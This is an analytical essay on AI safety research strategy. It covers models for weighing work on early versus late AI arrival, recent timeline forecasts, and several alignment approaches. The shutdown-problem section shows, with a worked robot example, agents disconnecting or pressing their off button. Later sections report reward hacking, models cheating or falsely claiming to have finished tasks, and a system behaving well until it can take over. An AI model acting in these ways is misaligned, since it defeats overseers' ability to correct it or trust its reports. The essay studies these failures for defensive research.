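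Research has diminishing returns when we are very unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that nobody has any idea where in this range the answer lies. One way to express this is to give each of the four tenfold steps (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on) a 25% chance of containing the answer. A total effort of 1,000 researcher-years then has a 25% chance of success, 10,000 has a 50% chance and 100,000 has a 75% chance. Each additional 25 percentage points requires ten times as much total work.

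In general, if the difficulty lies between a and b, the chance that a total of x researcher-years is enough is

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The value of a little extra work is the slope of this curve:

dP/dx = 1 / (x · ln(b/a))

Since ln(b/a) is fixed, the value of extra work is proportional to 1/x. In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points to the chance of success when the total is 1,000, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000. This constant could differ between two problems, but not by much. Cotton-Barratt points out that even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and another's only three, their constants would differ by a factor of two, so his simple models leave the constant out.

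Here x is all the work done before the deadline, including work that comes later, so an extra year of work isn't worth more just because it comes first. It is worth more in the early scenario because there will be less work in total.

### The direct model

Cotton-Barratt compares two ways to use a year of work today. It could go toward preparing for the possibility that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, which at the time meant by about 2035, or toward preparing for its arrival in the 50 years after that. Someone who expects AI early might study a specific method of giving a machine the right goals, assuming the machine will resemble current systems, while someone who expects it later might encourage students to enter the field.

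His direct model counts only what a year of work itself contributes:

v(early)/v(late) = p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × r(late)/r(early)

Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of the scenario, and n is the relevance of today's work, which is lower when nearsightedness is worse. The total work done by the deadline is r, which appears inverted because the value of extra work is proportional to 1/r. Nearsightedness was Ord's reason for postponing research on a distant danger, but here it favours research on the early scenario, because people can foresee the near future better.

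Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. By these estimates, a year of work aimed at the early scenario was worth about three times as much as a year aimed at the late one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early arrival was less likely.

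### The growth model

The direct model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he also tried the opposite extreme, in which all later work grows out of earlier work.

Suppose that people have done h researcher-years of work on a problem so far and that this total grows exponentially. One extra researcher-year raises it by the fraction 1/h. If the growth rate stays the same, the total will be larger by that fraction on every later date, including the deadline. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, the gain is ln(1 + 1/h), or roughly 1/h, whenever the deadline comes. The comparison becomes

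v(early)/v(late) = p(early)/p(late) × h(late)/h(early)

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work relevant to the late scenario as to the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

The models give different results because of how they treat the large amount of work that people will do if AI arrives late. In the direct model, all that work makes an extra year almost unnecessary. In the growth model, the extra year slightly increases all that work, which exactly cancels the disadvantage. The growth model therefore uses the ratio of past work, 3, instead of the ratio of total work, 10. It also leaves out the relevance ratio of 1.5, because it counts a year of work only for the later work it brings in. These changes account for the fivefold difference between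 3.3 and 0.66.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. Unlimited exponential growth is unrealistic, and assuming it favours the late scenario. But assuming that extra work has no influence on later work implies that recruiting is pointless, which is false. He concluded that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and that work for late arrival should concentrate on attracting more people. He also tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early arrival.

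### How far the answer depends on each estimate

Cotton-Barratt had only eight estimates of the probability ratio, which his colleagues gave after discussing it, and five of each other quantity. All the estimates came from one institute whose staff already took the risks of AI seriously. He didn't treat the results as conclusive, and warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse them.

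The estimates ranged from 0.17 to 1.7 for the probability ratio, from 0.5 to 3 for relevance, and from 1.4 to 30 for total work. The direct model gives 0.12 if every ratio takes its lowest value and 153 if every ratio takes its highest.

Changing one input at a time is more informative. With the other two at their medians, the result is 2.6 with the lowest probability ratio and 1.1 with the lowest relevance ratio, so early work stays ahead. With the lowest work ratio it is 0.46, which puts late work ahead. Early work comes out ahead only if the late scenario will receive more than about three times as much work in total as the early one. The ratio of past work can also reverse the growth model's result, which ranges from 0.22 to 2.2 depending on whose estimate is used.

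The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of total work, x, the value of extra work would be proportional to 1/√x. Ten times as much total work would then divide the value of extra work by 3.2 instead of 10, and the direct model would give 1.04, almost a tie.

### Forecasts in 2026

A forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 10 or 20 years used to count as early, but now often counts as late. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people who argued for "short timelines" meant that extremely advanced AI might come in as little as 10 or 20 years. In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that many people who expect it late now say 10 or 20 years, while those who expect it early say five or less.

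Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, meaning he thinks it is as likely to arrive before then as after. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's median for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, is 2038.

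These forecasts are about different events, and none exactly matches Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Ord chose his threshold because he thinks most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. The threshold is therefore a sensible deadline for safety research, even though a system might reach it without being superintelligent.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work, fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Estimates sometimes rise too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says that opinion reversed as he finished preparing a video on why experts had come to expect AGI later. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed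 AI agents as "slop" that would take another decade to work, but two months later he said that they were transforming his profession.

The evidence behind this reversal includes METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a human professional, doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Wiblin cautions that the tasks are clearly specified and that programming is only part of AI research.

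In a July 2026 interview, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was still 2038, although he could not rule out arrival within nine months (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). Ord argues that passing one test does not show how many abilities are still missing, that growth in computing power may slow, and that the largest recent gains are in tasks where a computer can check the answer. He was impressed when an AI system disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. But he thinks current systems have not yet shown the creativity to choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics.

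### The direct model with newer forecasts

The table below applies Cotton-Barratt's formula to these forecasts. The results are new calculations that the forecasters have not published. Each row counts arrival before the boundary date as early and all remaining probability as late. The relevance ratio stays at 1.5, and the last two columns use the median and lowest estimates of the work ratio.

| Forecast | Boundary | Chance early : late | Value early/late, work ratio 10 | Value early/late, work ratio 1.4 |
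|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's median (2015) | 2035 | 0.22 : 1 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| Ord | March 2031 | 20 : 80 | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 | 28 : 72 | 5.8 | 0.82 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50 : 50 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Erdil | 2045 | 50 : 50 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2033 | 63 : 37 | 26 | 3.6 |

With a work ratio of 10, early work is worth more in every row. Even Erdil's forecast, the slowest, gives an answer of 15 if the boundary is 20 years away, as it was in 2015. If the boundary is a few years away, the result again depends on the work ratio, because the lowest estimate of that ratio reverses the answer for both Ord and Kokotajlo.

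This ratio depends mainly on how fast the field grows. Suppose AI arrives in either three or 15 years. If the amount of safety research per year stays constant, the late scenario receives five times as much future work as the early one. If the amount grows by 10% a year, it receives just under ten times as much, and at 25% a year, about 29 times. Past work counts towards both totals, which lowers the ratio. The ratio is also lower if today's researchers concentrate on early arrival and produce little that will be useful later. Ord suspects that specialists may already be doing this, although he thinks governments and academics do far too little to prepare for early arrival.

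If the ratio of past work is still 3, the growth model gives 0.75 for Ord's forecast with the 2031 boundary and 1.2 for Kokotajlo's with the 2029 boundary. So the two models still disagree for someone who shares Ord's view of the next five years, but both favour work aimed at early arrival for someone who shares Kokotajlo's.

### Planning without a date

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between these forecasts. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and most forecasters are themselves very uncertain. Kokotajlo, who is usually described as expecting AI soon, gives a 10% chance that it arrives within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord's 80% range runs from three to 100 years. He recommends planning for the whole range.

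He compares a government that ignores the early part of the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as usual just because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting for certainty is no better, because it will probably come only when the system is about to arrive, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

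On Kokotajlo's forecast, a research project that would finish in January 2029 if it started now has a 72% chance of finishing in time. If it starts four years later and finishes in January 2033, the chance falls to 37%. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project that started in March 2026 has an 80% chance, and the same project started five years later has a chance between 50% and 80%. This is the best support for premise 2 in any of these works. It doesn't require a long chain of discoveries, because even a project of a few years can miss the deadline if it starts too late.

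Long projects can still be worthwhile on the same figures. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. With a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick alternative. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, which is roughly what Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies. The project would then have to be twice as good as the alternative, and Ord thinks some are 10 or 100 times as good. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should keep to it about half the time.

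Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the American government and the main AI methods may all have changed. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. A long project that relies on a particular company or politician may be useless by 2035. This is the nearsightedness problem again. But Ord accepts Cotton-Barratt's main point, that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and says that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

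Fear of embarrassment can distort these choices in both directions. Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid working on scenarios where AI arrives early, because 20 years of their work would look foolish if it didn't. According to Wiblin, Ord now sees people avoiding long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI overtook them. The prospect of regret doesn't show that the work was a bad bet in either case. Ord suggests that people specialise, with some doing work that can succeed quickly and others taking rare chances to build an institution over ten years, as long as someone is working on each plausible date.

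Researchers and funders may have to plan for different timelines. Forethought compares how much good a given effort could do if AI research were fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It concludes that experienced researchers who work on preventing an AI takeover and can start immediately should probably focus on the earliest date, and that funders should focus on a date nearer to 2035. Large sums are hard to spend well in two years because new organisations need time to hire and new researchers need time to train. If automation comes later, funders may also be able to pay for AI systems that do some of the research.

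Forethought also points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well, which Cotton-Barratt's models leave out. Two of its researchers separately estimated that the future would be worth 29% and 54% more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If a similar difference applied to Cotton-Barratt's two scenarios, his figure of 3.3 would fall to between 2.1 and 2.6. But the researchers describe many of their inputs as guesses and say they might have reached the opposite result on another day. Their distinction between researchers and funders is more useful than these figures, because it depends on how long hiring and training take, which people can observe.

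### Whether the decade after 2014 was spent well

Ord's assumption of 25 to 35 years looks a little long in hindsight, but the 2038 date in his own 2026 forecast is only slightly earlier, at 24 years after 2014. The chance of a much earlier date has changed more. The median estimate that Cotton-Barratt collected implies about an 18% chance of human-level AI by 2035, if it arrives within 70 years. Ord's 2026 forecast reaches 20% by early 2031. Judged by that forecast, the field had more reason to do direct research after 2014 than his essay suggested.

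Some of the people Ord was addressing now think they did too little to grow their movement. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. A commenter called Mjreard was reluctant to question what had been a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that large problems demand, and had several times drawn people and money away from efforts that were making it grow. Ulf Graf suggested that it could have learned from the School for Moral Ambition, which persuades people to choose meaningful careers over well-paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer mostly reflected her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. A few comments from members of one movement are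 weak evidence, and none of the commenters tried to estimate what the research had achieved.

Ord gives examples of slow projects that succeeded. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to consult them. Ord also almost decided against writing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets many people who work on these threats because they read it. Ord doesn't count the organisations that closed or the books that nobody read, but his examples do show that there was enough time after 2014 for work that needed years to have an effect.

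Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, safety work will run short of skilled people before it runs short of money. This is the most specific evidence about what the field lacks, and it would favour the view that the movement should have trained more researchers after 2014. But the shortage could also arise because donors' wealth grew faster than anyone could train researchers. Forethought expects the field's investments in AI companies to make it fairly rich if automation comes that early.

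## What can be learned about systems that do not yet exist

Premise 3 is that researchers can learn useful things about superintelligence before anyone builds it. They can't experiment on a system that doesn't exist, but they can reason about problems that any very capable system would raise, experiment on today's models, or prepare to hand the research over to later AI systems. Each approach assumes that a superintelligence will resemble, in some respect, something researchers can already study.

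### Theory

MIRI concentrated on theory. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out six topics that researchers could study without knowing how a superintelligence would work. They accepted that most of the work of aligning a real system can hardly begin until someone has designed it. But researchers can try to state early on exactly what problem the system should solve, and explain later why a particular design solves it.

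Some AI safety researchers have used computer chess as a model for this work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine a player's next move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that works through a tree of possible moves and replies. Searching the whole tree is infeasible, but programmers with this description know what their shortcuts should approximate.

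Soares and Fallenstein thought tests alone were not enough, because a capable system may find solutions that its designers haven't imagined. They cite an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts of the board that seemed relevant.

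In their section "Why Start Now?", Soares and Fallenstein grant that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but argue that making no preparations is a substantially larger risk. This is a good reason to do some research, but a weaker reason to pay for any particular project, since a funder can also wait or train researchers first. The problem Ord calls nearsightedness applies fully here. Soares and Fallenstein tried to limit it by choosing problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, whether it arrives in ten years or a hundred. Much of their theory still assumes a particular kind of system, roughly an agent that has goals and chooses actions for their expected results. That theory applies to a superintelligence only to the extent that the superintelligence is such an agent.

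### The shutdown problem

A developer can correct an ordinary program by switching it off and changing its code, but a system with goals may have a reason to prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein proposed studying a small version of this difficulty, called the shutdown problem. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the agent must still pursue its objectives effectively while on, which rules out a machine that does nothing.

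A single shutdown button is a very simple case, but *Human Control* (2023) argues that solving it is probably key to the general problem of correcting AI systems. Once a system is off, it is unlikely to resist further corrections, and a long interaction is a series of moments when the system could shut down. The paper splits each moment into three steps: the system acts, a person decides whether to tell it to shut down, and the system decides whether to obey. The system can therefore fail by ignoring the instruction, or earlier, by hiding a fault so that the person never gives the instruction.

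Suppose a factory robot expects to produce 100 units if it stays on. There is a 30% chance that its supervisor will press its shutdown button. The robot loses five units of output if it disconnects the button and one if it presses the button itself. The table shows the robot's expected score for each action, depending on how many units it counts a shutdown as worth.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disconnect it | Press it | Robot's choice |
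|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 95 | −1 | Disconnect it |
| 120 | 106 | 95 | 119 | Press it |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 99 | Leave it alone |

The last row is a simple form of "utility indifference", a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The designer compensates the robot for a shutdown with exactly what it would have gained by carrying on. Soares and Fallenstein called the technique a partial solution, and it has two weaknesses in this example. If a wire to the button comes loose and repairing it uses up two units, the robot scores 98 by repairing it and 100 by ignoring it, so it does not maintain its off switch. If the robot then learns to produce 140 units while the compensation stays at 100, leaving the button alone is worth 128 and disconnecting it is worth 135. To avoid this second problem, the compensation has to match the robot's changing estimate of what it would gain by carrying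 on exactly.

Too much compensation is also a problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives zero reward in the shutdown state and negative reward everywhere else, so it heads for shutdown. This makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of the pattern in the table, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines. He assumes that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). He also assumes that the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button will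 reliably prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably cause one.

Such an agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way. Exact indifference is easily lost, as the robot that learned to produce 140 units shows. Incomplete preferences may be more robust. Someone who can't decide between careers in law and music usually still can't decide after the law firm offers another $100 a year. If the person had been exactly indifferent, the $100 would have settled it. A robot with incomplete preferences between staying on and shutting down would not start disconnecting the button because its output had improved. Its designers would still have to train a neural network to have such preferences and keep them as it learns, which the theorem doesn't cover.

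Philosophers also dispute how much danger these results imply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks whether Thornley's argument supports a claim it calls "Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a related argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who reason that agents tend to avoid shutdown because most goals are easier to achieve while running. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on gives access to three others. If the four outcomes have random values, the best one requires shutdown only a quarter of the time. The paper objects that counting possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. It also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and that avoiding shutdown is not the same as pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe.

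Researchers have used theory to rule out some simple remedies and find specific weaknesses in others, without access to any system that could exploit those weaknesses. This work has not produced a design that developers can use. Current language models may not meet the conditions of Thornley's theorem, since a model whose choices change with the list of options it sees violates the first condition. The theorem would apply better to a later model that chose more consistently.

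### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI has lost most of its confidence in technical research. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new and largely unpublished programme, which sought foundations for AI that didn't depend on the methods used to train today's neural networks. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not include the 2014 agenda in this judgement, and a smaller group continued to develop it.

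In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that it had prioritised policy and public communication since 2023 because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, and in an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its fundraising appeal a year later, MIRI (2025) described its communications and governance teams and said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

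This verdict is about speed, and it doesn't imply that nobody can learn anything in advance. If theory is slow, funders have more reason to start it early, but less reason to begin a long theoretical project when they expect superintelligence within a few years. MIRI was also small, spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. One reader of the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before Einstein produced a theory that didn't need it.

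MIRI's own staff disagreed about the change. Lisa Thiergart thought research was MIRI's main strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators. When the Agent Foundations team left, a reader asked what purpose a pause in AI development would serve if nobody used the time to solve the problem. Someone on MIRI's side replied that its leaders had too little hope in the team's work to keep supporting it, but personally thought it was good that the work existed.

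### Learning from human preferences

Experiments on existing systems have had a clearer success. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define in a formula, such as a backflip. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r. It predicts that the person will choose clip A over clip B with probability

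P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two clips have equal scores, the person has a predicted 50% chance of preferring either one, and if one clip leads by two points, the chance that the person prefers it is 88%. The robot practises to raise its score while the person compares new clips. It learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

Five years later OpenAI used the same approach on language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, calls the method today's primary alignment technique. A safety method that researchers developed on simulated robots and video games thus worked on far more capable systems of a very different kind.

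The method lets people convey a goal without writing it down, but it doesn't improve their judgement. In the earlier example of the text assistant, the reward model learns Q + E, the real worth of an answer plus the rater's error. The researchers saw the consequence in 2017, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The early experiments therefore revealed a lasting fault in a useful method, since the same weakness appears in language models, which may learn to agree with users instead of correcting them.

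### Whether safety methods survive in stronger models

Results from today's models apply to superintelligence only if failures and their remedies change predictably as capability grows. Preference learning is encouraging, but it is only one case, and it has been used only on systems weak enough for people to judge much of what they did.

Some newer evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. AI agents searched for training methods that reduced each fault in small open models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues applied the best method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the improvement persisted. It also persisted in nearly all of a separate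 set of tests, in which an AI auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents tried to improve only one test score, their remedy did not generalise, which suggests that finding a remedy that carries over requires several different measures of the fault.

In a second experiment, a weaker system looked for remedies for a stronger one's faults. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on an index of general capability, against Sonnet's 156. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score to 65% in an audit covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is only limited evidence that a weaker system can align a stronger one. The gap between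 the models was small, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers measured success with the same kind of audit that Sonnet was trying to improve.

Ordinary alignment training has not removed these faults from the leading models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites the developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. The paper notes that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks become harder. *The Alignment Project*, a UK government research grant programme, describes today's methods for training and controlling AI as probably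 insufficient for future systems.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

If researchers can't work out how to align a superintelligence themselves, they may be able to build AI systems that can. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that people could leave part of the problem to early systems smarter than humans, provided that they could sufficiently trust those systems' research. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), where the "safety tax" means the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe, Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that moderately advanced systems may work out much of the theory that people would need for stronger ones.

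If he is right, researchers today don't need a complete theory of superintelligence. They need to make moderately advanced systems trustworthy, which is a nearer and easier target. The plan depends on a period when AI systems are good enough to do safety research but not yet too dangerous or deceptive to use for it, and on someone using that period to do the research. If later research would be more productive than earlier research, it may make sense to save some money for it.

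Chen and colleagues tested how well current systems do such work. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions as training data. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

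(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved, so raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests (the nth root of the product of n scores), so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

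For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

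Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it, and researchers at the leading companies might have done better than these 28. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

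The most important limitation is the choice of task. Every fault already had public tests, so an agent could find out within about an hour whether an idea had worked. Nobody has such a test for a fault that appears only in more capable systems. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to show up only during days of independent work, which would make each experiment much slower. They worry that alignment research could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

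Resolution is betting that theory can make up for some of this missing feedback. Researchers from AISI and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded it to combine theoretical work with heavy use of AI agents. Its main funding is the grant described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Its founders think that AI companies mostly react to the faults they observe, and so cannot tell in advance when their fixes will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to have reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them.

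One reason to expect a future system to be safe could be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training continues for long enough on enough data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks. For example, it is studying debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Game theory might show that honest argument is the best strategy for both systems, but that result would be useless if practical training never led them to it, so a theory of learning would have to establish whether it does.

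Theory also gives Resolution a second way to reject bad ideas. If AI agents produce thousands of proposals, people can use proofs as well as experiments to decide which to discard. The founders think the approach has become feasible because AI agents have improved rapidly at programming since late 2025 and more recently at mathematics. But they think current systems lack the best researchers' judgement about which questions to ask, and they are not confident that automation will work in time.

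### What people have to understand first

Someone has to check the research that AI systems produce. Soares and Fallenstein argued that no problem in AI is safe to delegate to a highly intelligent system that has a reason to deceive its programmers. Even with an honest system, people need to understand what they are asking for. For example, a person who knows probability theory can ask a machine for faster ways to approximate its rules, but before anyone had worked out the theory, people could only have asked for "good ways" to revise beliefs and would have struggled to tell whether the answer was right.

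People can delegate a great deal of work when the question is exact. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than people could reasonably check by hand. There is no similarly exact definition of safety for a superintelligence. Resolution's founders remark that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People would have to choose the definition of safety, or at least check it, before trusting an AI system's proof of safety.

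Bowkis and colleagues identify judgements that people would find hard to check even if the AI systems weren't trying to sabotage the work. One is how well a measurement, such as an honesty test, predicts what a more powerful system will do when it could cause serious harm. Another is how to combine many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of the risk. Suppose ten studies indicate that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. A reader who overlooks the shared assumption will be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each study is correct.

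They expect these problems to be worse in research by AI systems than in research by people. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Developers also train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes only the errors reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose the remaining errors, but in alignment, people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

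Bowkis and colleagues think the two main ways to train AI systems for such judgements both have unsolved problems. Developers could train a system on similar tasks that are easier to check, but would then need to know that its skill carries over to the harder ones. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier parts for people to check, as in a debate that narrows to one disputed step. Some parts would still require judgement, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are related.

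Researchers can study these problems before superintelligence exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts to supervise AI systems on tasks that experts can grade, to see which supervision methods help them most. Another suggestion is to give a model a research problem that people solved after its training data ends, so that the researchers know the answer but the model doesn't. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. This is a strong case for early funding, because people need the results before they can safely hand the research over to AI.

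### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think all these approaches face the same obstacle. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development at the moment when a system becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. They argue that people can test their methods safely only before that moment, but the methods have to work after it. Earlier lessons will still apply only if people also have a correct theory of how AI minds change across that point, and they can't safely test that theory on systems that have passed it.

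They compare this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. Someone might first make him pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Tricking an AI system into thinking it has a chance to take over would not solve the problem, because a system people can fool differs from one they can't, and fake opportunities differ from real ones.

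Yudkowsky and Soares also describe Newton's mechanics, which made accurate predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. In their example, aliens offer to reward humanity for an interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's laws would have an enormous amount of evidence for them and only small anomalies against them, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator would stop these scientists from launching because of that discrepancy.

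The best reply is that people don't have to go from current AI to superintelligence in one step. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps researchers align the next and assess whether it is safe. If the difference between generations stays small, the older generation may be able to do the extra research needed. People could also repeatedly test their theory of how AI minds change by making predictions from one generation and checking them on the next, so the theory would have had some testing by the time it mattered most.

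Newton's mechanics can also support this reply. His formula underestimates momentum by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, and by about 13% at half the speed of light. Engineers who sent faster and faster probes would notice the growing error long before they attempted the delivery. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI system might give no such warning, because it would behave well until it could take over. A small increase in capability could give such a system its first real opportunity, and so cause a large change in its behaviour.

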